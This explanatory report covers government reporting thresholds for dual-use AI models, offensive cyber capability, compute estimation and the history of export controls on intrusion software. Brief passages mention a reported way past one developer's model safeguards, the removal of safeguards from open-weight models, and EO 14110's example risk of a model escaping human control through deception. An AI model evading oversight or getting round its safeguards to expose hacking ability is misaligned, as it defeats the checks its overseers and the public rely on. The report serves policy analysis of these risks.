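# Dual-Use Foundation Models: Offensive Cyber Capabilities and Government Reporting Thresholds

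## Reporting thresholds, training compute and offensive cyber capability

A reporting threshold is a rule that determines which developers of artificial intelligence (AI) must tell a government about the models they build. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote for the state's governor, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a measurable quantity with a fixed value and places whoever exceeds it under closer scrutiny. Such rules are common outside AI. For instance, the Federal Reserve applies extra supervision to US banks with $250 billion or more in assets.

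A company that plans to offer a model in the European Union must notify the European Commission if training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under the current text of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 52*), the notice is due within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of it becoming known that it will, so the deadline has probably passed by the time training ends. California's SB 53 starts at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and adds a test of annual revenue for its heavier duties. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 invites developers to let the US government measure how well a model can attack computer systems, but does not require it. Each of these rules is based on a different fact about the model or its developer, and much of the dispute over AI reporting is about which fact to use.

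### Foundation models and training compute

The rules apply to foundation models, which developers train on broad data and people can adapt to many tasks. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 defines a dual-use foundation model, roughly, as one that performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threaten security.

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to an input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Many developers keep them on their own servers and sell access over the internet. In an open-weight release, the developer lets anyone download the weights and then loses control of them, as Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The *Glossary* of the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency for telecommunications policy, adds that users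 of an open model can remove superficial safeguards and run it with more permissions than its developer intended. The timing of a report to a government therefore matters a good deal, because a report that arrives after an open release can still inform the government but can't lead to the model's recall.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a processor widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, 10,000 A100s would take a little over five weeks to perform 10^25 operations and a year to perform 10^26. Real runs take longer because chips rarely reach their rated speed. The paper estimates the cost at roughly $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, based on a rental price it calls rather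 optimistic and excluding staff and all computing apart from the final large training run.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4, 3.8 × 10^25 for Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B and 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3. Its database, which runs to about mid-2025, contains 33 models over 10^25. Most of the figures are outside estimates. Where a developer had published too little, Epoch AI often inferred compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models of known compute. The largest models have grown since. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the computing power behind notable models has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that pace it rises tenfold in just under two years, which equals the gap between the European and Californian thresholds.

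### Offensive cyber capability

Offensive cyber capability is a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws or to carry out stages of an intrusion, either alone or by helping a person. An intrusion usually begins with a search for a flaw in software that the target uses. The attacker then turns the flaw into an exploit, a working method of making the software do something its owner never allowed, and uses it to gain access to one machine. From there the attacker moves through the network and gathers passwords and permissions to reach a goal, such as copying data or shutting down a system. Because a model may be good at one stage and poor at another, testers use both short exercises on a single flaw and simulated networks that require many linked steps.

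Defenders also carry out the early stages every day. They look for flaws in order to repair them, and often have to prove that a flaw is exploitable before anyone treats the repair as urgent. One example is PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. Researchers had suspected a weakness in PHP in 2024 but could not work out how anyone would attack through it, according to an account by the BBC's Joe Tidy relayed in *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* (Tredger, 2026). In August 2026 the security firm Calif found a critical flaw with help from an OpenAI model, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a Google team using several AI tools independently found that flaw and a second one some weeks later. PHP's maintainers released emergency repairs on October 21. By then details had reportedly leaked, and British and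 EU cyber agencies had advised organisations to take systems offline. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies had also seen attempts to exploit the flaws before the repairs came out.

The model would have contributed much the same if Calif had been a criminal group. Attackers and defenders both have to find a flaw and show that it is usable, and the outcome then depends on who knows about it, and for how long, before it is repaired. OpenAI presented the find as proof that AI can give defenders a head start. Calif was less enthusiastic, saying that it had used only generally available models and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. This suggests a modest uplift (the improvement a model gives a person over what existing tools allow) for a novice, but it also means that a skilled attacker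 would have needed no special access.

### The government bodies involved

Six government bodies recur in the history of these rules:

- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the US Commerce Department, administers export controls on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in the Commerce Department, tests AI models.
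- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US signals intelligence agency, and under Executive Order 14409 its director decides which models have cyber capabilities above a classified threshold.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the US Department of Homeland Security, directs the cyber defence of civilian federal systems and supports operators of critical infrastructure.
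- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models before release, by agreement with developers and without a statutory mandate, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives the notifications that the AI Act requires, under the passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*.

### Reporting, access, licensing and export control

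Governments have four powers over a new model, which differ mainly in what the developer may do in the meantime. Under a reporting obligation, the developer must inform the government but may carry on. Executive Order 14110, as Heim and Koessler summarise it, required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to notify the government of planned training, describe how they protected the weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to expose dangerous behaviour. Other reporting duties concern events after release. California's legislature wanted prompt reports of serious incidents so that the authorities could monitor and respond if dangerous capabilities emerged, according to the findings of SB 53 reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

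Government access before release goes further than reporting, because officials can test the model themselves and need not rely on the developer's account. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), provides for a voluntary arrangement in which the government gets up to 30 days of access to a model before the developer gives it to other trusted partners.

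Licensing requires a developer to wait for permission. Executive Order 14409 states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. Some proposals for international agreements still include licensing. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify compute thresholds. The strictest would ban training above 10^24 operations and require licensing or monitoring from 10^22, a thousandth of the EU's threshold. Two others would ban training only above 10^27 and regulate it from 10^25.

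Export controls restrict transfers to foreign countries or foreign people. In January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered, among other things, the weights of closed models trained on more than 10^26 operations. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, BIS considered compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. The government never enforced the rule, and BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a new rule about chips and remote computing.

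By then the Commerce Department had used export controls on AI models in another way. On June 12, 2026, it sent the developer Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could access the company's Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reporting that a US company had warned officials of a way past the models' safeguards that exposed their full cyber capabilities. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, and it disabled the models for everyone. DW reported that the department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) dates the return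 of global access to Fable 5 to July 1.

Mayer Brown calls the letter unprecedented. BIS had previously advised that remote use of software was not an export, and a customer sued to have the directive struck down. The episode also shows that the four powers are less separate in practice than on paper. An executive order had disclaimed any licensing of releases, but the disclaimer covered only the order's own section. Ten days after the order, a licence requirement under a different law took a released model off the market worldwide.

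### Compute, capability and revenue as triggers

A trigger is the fact that brings a developer under a duty. The rules and bills so far have used three.

| Trigger | When the developer knows | How an outsider could check | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, from the plan for the run | Records of the company that supplies the computing | EU AI Act (10^25); SB 53 (10^26) |
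| Tested capability | After training and testing | By repeating the tests, given access to the model | Executive Order 14409 (classified level) |
| Revenue or spending | Revenue after the year ends; spending from the budget | Company accounts | SB 53 (over $500 million a year, combined with compute); California's vetoed SB 1047 ($100 million in training cost) |

The quantities used in reporting thresholds are all proxies for danger, and those closest to danger tend to be the hardest to measure. Heim and Koessler explain that more training compute generally lowers a model's loss (its prediction error), that lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and that greater capability tends to go with greater risk. None of these links is perfect, so compute is a very crude proxy for risk. A capability test skips the first two links, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that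 it is still a proxy, because harm also depends on who uses the model and how well the targets are defended.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends starting from the purpose of the rule. If a government wants to discourage misuse of a dual-use ability such as hacking, it should sort models by their results on tests of that ability. But test results arrive late, and a government can hardly hold a developer to rules for the training stage if the developer learns only afterwards that they applied. People also have to agree on which tests to trust. Training compute is known early, and the company that supplies the chips could in principle confirm the figure without seeing the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that, in practice, the EU, the US and the UK all rely on developers' self-reported figures.

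A capability trigger can also be relative. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This threshold rises as the best models improve, without new legislation. But a model that can break into networks drops out of scope once the best models are more than a year ahead of it, even though its ability to do so hasn't declined.

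Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a developer's models are, but a better measure of whether the developer can afford to comply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises against relying on general measures of company size. A size test could miss small developers of influential models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, and could cover huge firms from other industries that are only trying out AI. SB 53 avoids the second problem by applying its revenue test only to developers already over the compute threshold. The California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change these definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. It must consider how early and how easily a developer can know that it is covered, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

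### Harmless models caught and dangerous models missed

Any reporting trigger can catch a harmless model, which wastes the time of the developer and of officials, or miss a dangerous one. Moving the threshold to reduce one error increases the other. Epoch AI lists 33 models over 10^25 and gives a compute figure for 25 of them, only two of which exceed 10^26. The other 23 would be reported under a threshold of 10^25 but not under one of 10^26. Reporting them would be needless paperwork if they are harmless, and leaving them out would mean missed warnings if they are dangerous. Their compute does not settle which is the case.

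Each trigger has weaknesses. As *Beyond Training* (2026) describes, current compute thresholds ignore the operations a model uses after training, when it works on a problem, although extra computing at that stage can raise a smaller model's performance to the level of a larger one. A capability test misses a dangerous model if the testers fail to bring out its full ability, and it can raise a false alarm if the exercise is much easier than attacking a real, defended network. A revenue test misses a start-up with a strong model and few sales. In the findings of SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may then need further legislation.

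The EU's procedure includes a correction for each error. Under Article 52, a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold may argue that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk (the Act's term for the large-scale risks of the most capable models). The article also allows the Commission to designate a model that nobody reported to it. This second correction is weaker because the Commission must first discover the model some other way, whereas a developer has good reason to point out that its own model is harmless.

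The consequences of a false alarm depend on what the threshold triggers. A false alarm takes some staff time under a reporting duty, but under a licensing rule it delays a product, including for defenders who would have used it to find flaws in their own systems. Heim and Koessler conclude that crude measures should trigger only light duties and that heavier duties should wait for better measures. They would use compute as a first filter to select models for notification and testing, then base the required safeguards on the test results. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* reaches a similar conclusion more reluctantly, saying that compute thresholds work best as a filter "if" governments use them at all. This approach assumes that few dangerous models fall below the compute threshold. Better tests would not catch those that do, because testers would never receive them.

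## Up to October 2023: how AI models came to be classed as dual-use

In export control, an item is dual-use if it has both civilian and military uses. Many governments coordinate their lists of dual-use items through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had 41 member states in 2015. The members drew up their first lists in 1996 and revise them by consensus every December, and each state then writes the changes into its own law. A company can make and sell a listed item at home but may need a licence to export it. Export officials had already spent ten years trying to apply the term to hacking tools when the White House applied it to AI models in October 2023.

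### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added two kinds of surveillance technology to their dual-use list: systems that monitor internet traffic, and the tools behind "intrusion software". Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* describes the second as spyware of the kind known as "state trojans". Supporters hoped that restricting its sale would protect activists and dissidents from repressive governments.

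The definition covered software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective measures. The software also had to extract or alter data, or change a program's "standard execution path" so that the program would run instructions from outside. Changing the path in this way is roughly what an exploit does. A note exempted debuggers, reverse-engineering tools and a few other products.

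The members controlled the technology for developing intrusion software and the systems and software that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with it, but not intrusion software itself. In *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) write that the apparent reason for the exclusion was to let researchers keep exchanging samples of malicious code. They argue that this failed because researchers by then needed to exchange the tools that find flaws and build exploits automatically, which the list covered.

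The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the US draft, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, in May 2015. It would have required a licence to export the controlled items anywhere except Canada. BIS said the controls covered penetration-testing products, which security firms use to attack a client's network with permission, as well as proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Officials would normally refuse a licence for anything that supported rootkits (software that hides an intruder's presence) or exploits for flaws still unknown to the software's maker. BIS admitted that it did not know what effect the rule would have, and asked companies whether it would harm their legitimate research.

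### Why security researchers objected

Almost 300 comments arrived. According to a later rule in the Federal Register (2022), many commenters said that the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate, that licensing would burden legitimate security work, and that the control on technology could cripple research.

Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, and colleagues had already argued that the definition of intrusion software confused a technique with one of its uses. One of their examples was Detours, a Microsoft software library that intercepts a running program and changes what it does next. Defenders use it to monitor and repair software, yet it fits both the definition of intrusion software and the description of a controlled tool for making it. Another was BlackICE, an early personal firewall for Windows, which installed itself by changing the operating system's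 execution path. Researchers were also developing programs that generate exploits automatically, partly to work out which flaws most urgently needed repair. In Engadget's *Weaponizing code* (2015), Bratus added that an exploit proves a flaw exists, so a researcher without one cannot show that a published finding is true.

Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, makes a deeper criticism of the attempt to define software by capability alone. The drafters wanted a technical description that would spare officials from judging anyone's intent. Bratus replies that no program has a "standard" path that an inspector could read from its code. The standard path is whatever the developers meant the program to do, and in general no technical method can recover their intent. Even a security patch makes a program follow instructions that came from outside. On this account, the definition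 amounts to "software that makes a program do what its programmers did not intend", which includes most repairs.

This is a strong argument against the 2013 wording but a weaker one against having any controls. Bratus and colleagues proposed a replacement that would have controlled software that sends data out of a device or network without informed permission. This would separate spyware from a debugger much better, but it depends on whether somebody gave permission, which isn't a property of the code either.

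### How the US narrowed its rule

The United States dropped the 2015 draft and renegotiated the controls with the other Wassenaar members in 2016 and 2017. In December 2017 the group published narrower text. The new text limited the controls on hardware and software to "command and control" functions, exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident, and excluded products that only deliver ordinary software updates.

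BIS put this version into US law through an interim rule, the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021). The rule added a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, that lets companies send the listed items to most destinations without applying for a licence. The exception does not cover certain countries, many foreign government customers, or cases where the company knows or has reason to know that someone will use the item against a computer system without the owner's authorisation. After companies asked for time to prepare, BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2022) moved the start date from January 19 to March 7, 2022.

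This time BIS received 12 comments. One commenter warned that researchers would have to check whether a foreign collaborator was acting for a government before talking to them. BIS agreed that some would have to, but kept the requirement. Exporters had made 980 shipments in 2020 in the older control categories that the rule amended, and BIS estimated that 120 of them would now need a licence.

The changes added what the capability definition had left out, namely why someone was sharing a tool, who would receive it, and whether the target's owner had agreed. A definition based only on what a tool can do will always cover attackers and defenders alike, because their copies are identical. Its drafters can either add exceptions based on use, as BIS did, or keep the definition broad and impose only a light obligation. Exceptions suit a penetration-testing product with a known buyer better than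 a general AI model, whose developer cannot know during training what millions of later users will do with it. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), who place the dispute in historical context, found that rigorous definitions of cyber weapons were still ambiguous in many ways.

### Executive Order 13984 and foreign users of US cloud services

Another approach is to monitor the customers of a service that attackers need. On January 19, 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump signed *Executive Order 13984* (2021), which concerned companies that rent out servers (infrastructure as a service). Foreign hackers were renting US servers to steal data and attack critical infrastructure, then moving to other machines and destroying the evidence before investigators could obtain records. Foreign resellers made the hackers even harder to trace. O'Brien (2021), in *Statement from National Security Advisor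 Robert C. O'Brien*, called this a longstanding security loophole.

The order gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The companies would record each customer's name, address, national identification number, means of payment and the internet addresses they connected from. Commerce could also restrict accounts for particular foreign persons, or for countries where significant numbers of people misused US servers. The order defined "malicious" activity as activity without legal authorisation that compromised a computer system or its data. This avoided the Wassenaar problem because the definition depended on how someone used a server rather than on the server's capabilities.

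The 2021 order does not mention AI. Executive Order 14110 made the link to AI in October 2023 by telling Commerce to require reports from cloud companies whose foreign customers used their servers to train large AI models with potential uses in malicious cyber activity. In his accompanying letter to the Speaker of the House, published as the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), President Biden presented this as a further step against the same national emergency over foreign hacking. The 2021 order had thus provided a precedent for getting information from the computing supplier instead of the user.

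### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced that seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had agreed to voluntary commitments. They promised to have internal and external testers red-team their models for misuse and national security risks, including biological and cyber risks, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that testers would check whether a new model could aid hacking campaigns or make weapons easier to develop. In *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2023) said companies had to assess these risks before release and make the results public.

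The model-specific promises did not cover any model already released. The text reproduced in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* limits them to models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model then on the market. The threshold was relative, with no compute figure or test score, so somebody would have to judge whether a new model exceeded it. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), an Associated Press report, noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

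Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, welcomed the commitments but said they had to lead to binding regulation, according to CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). When eight more companies joined in September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a bridge to government action and said an executive order was coming. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) says the companies intended to keep their promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

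### The definition in Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on October 30, 2023. Its definition of a dual-use foundation model has five elements, of which four describe the kind of model and only one concerns danger.

The model must have been trained on broad data, so a system trained only on chess games or X-ray images would not qualify. The model also "generally uses self-supervision", meaning it learns from data that nobody has labelled by hand, for example by predicting the next word of a text and checking the guess against the actual word. Because the definition says "generally", it can also cover models trained in other ways.

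Third, the model must have at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model with 50 billion parameters clearly passes and one with 5 billion clearly fails, but the wording is loose enough that lawyers could argue about one with 12 billion. Fourth, the model must be applicable across a wide range of contexts. These conditions exclude small or specialised systems, even those that are excellent at breaking into computers. A program built solely to find and exploit software flaws, for example, would probably fall outside the definition.

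The NTIA adopted the definition for its July 2024 report on open-weight models. It noted that AI researchers use "foundation model" more broadly, without a minimum size, and that not every foundation model has dual-use capabilities. In the report, the agency nonetheless used "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms, and "open foundation model" to mean a dual-use foundation model whose weights the public can obtain.

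A model meets the last element, the test of danger, if it shows "high levels of performance" at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy, public health or safety, or if someone could "easily" modify it to do so. Testers have to measure that performance, and their results depend on elicitation, the effort they make to bring out the model's full ability through tools, prompts and repeated attempts. The phrase about modification also covers abilities the model has not yet shown, so a developer might have to consider, for instance, what a short period of extra training on hacking exercises would add. The order defines "watermarking" and "floating-point operation" but not "easily" or "high levels of performance", so two careful people could test the same model and classify it differently.

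### The three example risks

The definition introduces its three examples of dangerous performance with "such as", so other kinds can count too. One example is making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another is escaping human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. The NTIA called this risk "as-yet speculative" in 2024 because the AI agents of the time could not carry out complex or open-ended tasks by themselves.

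The cyber example is a model that enables "powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" against many possible targets. Unlike the weapons example, it does not mention non-experts, so a model that made skilled hackers much faster would fit even if it were useless to beginners. The example also pairs discovery with exploitation, so a model that finds flaws but cannot exploit them fits poorly. A model that can attack only one obscure product does not fit, because the example specifies many possible targets.

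The order's example doesn't cover several common uses of AI in cybercrime. Writing a convincing fraudulent email involves no software vulnerability, and neither does moving through a network with stolen passwords, although that can be the most damaging part of an intrusion. A model that was very good at either task might still meet the general wording about serious risks to security, but the order included no guidance to help developers decide.

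The word "offensive" again raises the difficulty that Bratus had described, because defenders also want models that can discover and exploit flaws automatically. The same White House order gave the Defense and Homeland Security departments 180 days to complete pilot projects using AI, such as large language models, to find and repair vulnerabilities in important government systems. A model good enough for that work could well have met the order's definition. The drafters wrote no exemption for defensive research, but they needed one less than BIS had in 2015, because the order only required companies to report, while the BIS draft would have made them wait for a licence.

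### Why safeguards did not exempt a model

A model meets the definition even if its developer has added technical safeguards to stop users from accessing its dangerous abilities. The order does not explain why, but its other provisions suggest the reasons. A safeguard such as training a model to refuse harmful requests changes how it responds to ordinary users but may leave much of the underlying ability in place. Anyone who steals the weights can try to remove the safeguard, as can users of an open model. The order accordingly required developers to report who owned and possessed the weights and how they protected them.

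An exemption would also have let developers decide for themselves whether they had to report. A company could have added a filter and declared the risky use blocked without reporting the model, and officials would not have known about it until the filter failed. The order instead required developers to report their red-team results and describe what they had done to meet safety objectives, which gave officials a chance to judge whether the safeguards were any good. Developers who invested heavily in safeguards still had to report.

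### The case for acting early, and the doubts

The order's statements of purpose and policy are based on the speed of AI progress and the principle that developers and officials should test systems and reduce their risks before anyone uses them. They do not cite any attack carried out with an AI model. Biden's letter to the Speaker likewise refers to models with "potential capabilities" for malicious cyber activity. Officials already regarded foreign hacking as an emergency, and they wanted to know early if a new technology was about to make it worse. The order required the Energy Department's testing tools, which covered threats to critical infrastructure among other things, to be able to assess "near-term extrapolations" of AI capabilities, so that the tests would not be out of date by the time they were ready.

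Much of the relevant evidence was also likely to be inside the companies. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, issued guidance on red-teaming, developers had to hand over the results of any tests they had conducted in certain areas. These included finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them, biological weapons, and the possibility that a model could copy itself. The weakness of this arrangement was that a developer had no hacking results to report if it had run no hacking tests.

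The published doubts concerned different things. The Associated Press and Scharre had questioned whether voluntary promises would bind anyone, which was an argument for stronger rules, not against the risk. The NTIA's later scepticism about AI agents concerned loss of control, but it also bears on hacking, because an agent that cannot complete long, open-ended tasks cannot carry out a long intrusion. It could still help a person with one stage, though, and the definition covered models that enabled an operation as well as any that might conduct one alone. The researchers' earlier objection to the Wassenaar controls applied more directly. If officials could not distinguish attackers' tools from defenders' in 2013, calling a general model's ability "offensive" would not help them do so in 2023.

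The evidence at the time was thin. That was a fairly good reason to ask developers for more information, but it did little to justify anything stricter than a reporting requirement.

### A definition based on capability and a trigger based on compute

Developers had to begin reporting while they were planning or training a model, before tests could show whether it met the capability definition. The order therefore instructed the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting. Until it did, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

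The definition and the reporting trigger could therefore cover different models. A developer would not have to report a model that met the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model if it was trained with compute below the threshold, but would have to report a harmless model trained with compute above it.

For foreign customers of US cloud companies, the order classed a model as having potential capabilities for malicious cyber activity if it needed more than 10^26 operations and its training ran on a sufficiently large computing cluster. This classification did not depend on any test of the model's hacking ability. Commerce could replace these interim conditions and had to keep the developers' reporting conditions up to date. It proposed rules under the order in 2024.

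## October 2023: the 10^26 threshold and how training compute is counted

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions for reporting, section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, the White House order of October 2023, applied three interim thresholds:

- **General models:** developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
- **Biological models:** the threshold fell to 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general figure, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the sequences of DNA or proteins.
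- **Computing clusters:** anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power if it had a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second. The machines had to be in a single data centre, linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

The figures for models are total operations over a whole training run, while the figure for clusters is in operations per second. The order counted both integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers) and floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers that can have a fractional part), so a developer could not stay under the threshold by training in whole numbers.

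The executive order set no separate threshold for offensive cyber capability. For foreign customers of US cloud companies, a model met the cyber condition only if it met both the general threshold and the cluster threshold, which made the condition narrower than the rule for developers. If a foreign customer had split a run of more than 10^26 operations between two data centres, neither fast enough to meet the cluster threshold, the model would not have met the cyber condition.

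The lower threshold for biology models mattered. Epoch AI searched for publicly disclosed biology models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none, so the general threshold of 10^26 would have covered none of the models known from that search. A specialised hacking model trained with 10^25 operations would also have fallen below the general threshold. The order does not explain why biology got a lower threshold and hacking did not. One possible reason is that biological sequences are a distinct kind of data, whereas most general language models learn from computer code, so a lower threshold for models trained on code would have covered nearly all of them.

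### Why 10^26

The order gives no reason for the figure. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about a fifth of that many operations. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model in its data to pass 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, almost sixteen months after President Biden signed the order.

The general threshold therefore probably covered no public model on the day it took effect. The voluntary commitments of July 2023 similarly applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market. The drafters may have wanted to learn about the next generation of models without burdening the developers of existing ones, but this is an inference from the numbers.

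The threshold was unlikely to stay above the leading models for long. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold set at five times the training compute of the largest model would be reached in about a year.

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that developers keep finding better ways to improve a model after its main training run, so a model of a given size may become more dangerous than similar models are today. They suggested that regulators could allow for this by setting a lower threshold as a safety buffer. Nothing in the order shows whether its drafters did so.

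### Estimating compute from parameters and data

The usual way to estimate the compute of a language model is to multiply three numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token.

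Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. This is nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 but well short of the American threshold of 10^26. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 with a model of the same size.

The multiplier of six is approximate. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the carbon emissions of training, gives a typical range of five to eight and uses six as its baseline. That range puts the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B between 3.2 × 10^25 and 5.1 × 10^25 operations, so the uncertainty does not affect which thresholds the model exceeds. It would matter for a model close to a threshold.

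The formula also assumes a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters to process every token. Many developers build models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, the calculation should use 40 billion, which makes the compute estimate one-tenth of what the full count would give.

A model with fewer parameters can require more compute if it is trained on more data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include calculations for several unnamed small models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took about 7.5 × 10^22 operations. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 operations, nearly twice as many.

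### Estimating compute from chips and time

Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Chips lose time while they wait for data or for one another, so the figure is always below 100%.

A cluster just at the order's interim reporting threshold can perform 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, it would reach the interim model threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. At 40% utilisation, it would take about 29 days. The two thresholds are therefore reasonably consistent, because a cluster just large enough to require reporting could train a model that also requires reporting in about a month.

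The European Commission uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip, so a cluster would have needed roughly 100,000 H100s to reach the order's threshold for clusters. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. A single training run using all of that capacity at 40% utilisation would pass 10^26 operations in about two days.

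Utilisation is usually the least certain number in the calculation. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, applies the hardware formula to each stage of training separately. A stage of continued training on long texts ran at 85% utilisation, and a stage of reinforcement learning ran at 56%. Using measured figures like these, *Thomson* puts the larger model at about 4.6 × 10^23 operations, some 2.2 times the result of assuming 30% utilisation throughout.

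An error of that size may not matter if the model is far from a threshold. Even at 100% utilisation, which is impossible, the hardware used to train the larger Thomson model could have performed only 7.1 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of the European threshold. A developer can always calculate this upper limit from the number of chips and the hours they ran.

The two methods require different evidence. Anyone can apply the formula for parameters and data if the developer publishes both figures. The hardware formula requires records of chips and hours, which a cloud company has for its customers. Without either kind of evidence, outsiders estimate compute from benchmark scores, which can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Epoch AI tested this method on Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese open-weight model whose true figure is 7.9 × 10^24, and got an estimate of 1.5 × 10^25. That estimate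 would have wrongly placed the model above the European threshold.

### What counts as training

Both formulas were easiest to apply when developers trained a model once on a large body of text and then released it. Training now has many stages, and some of the computing that improves a model happens outside the model. Section 4.2 of the order sets a threshold for training compute but has no rules on which stages count toward it.

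The European Commission published such rules in July 2025. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the AI Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Developers should in general count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. The annex applies this principle to particular cases:

| Computing used for | Counts towards 10^25? |
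|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that the public cannot access, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one or starts from | Yes |
| Training a "parent" model for distillation | No |
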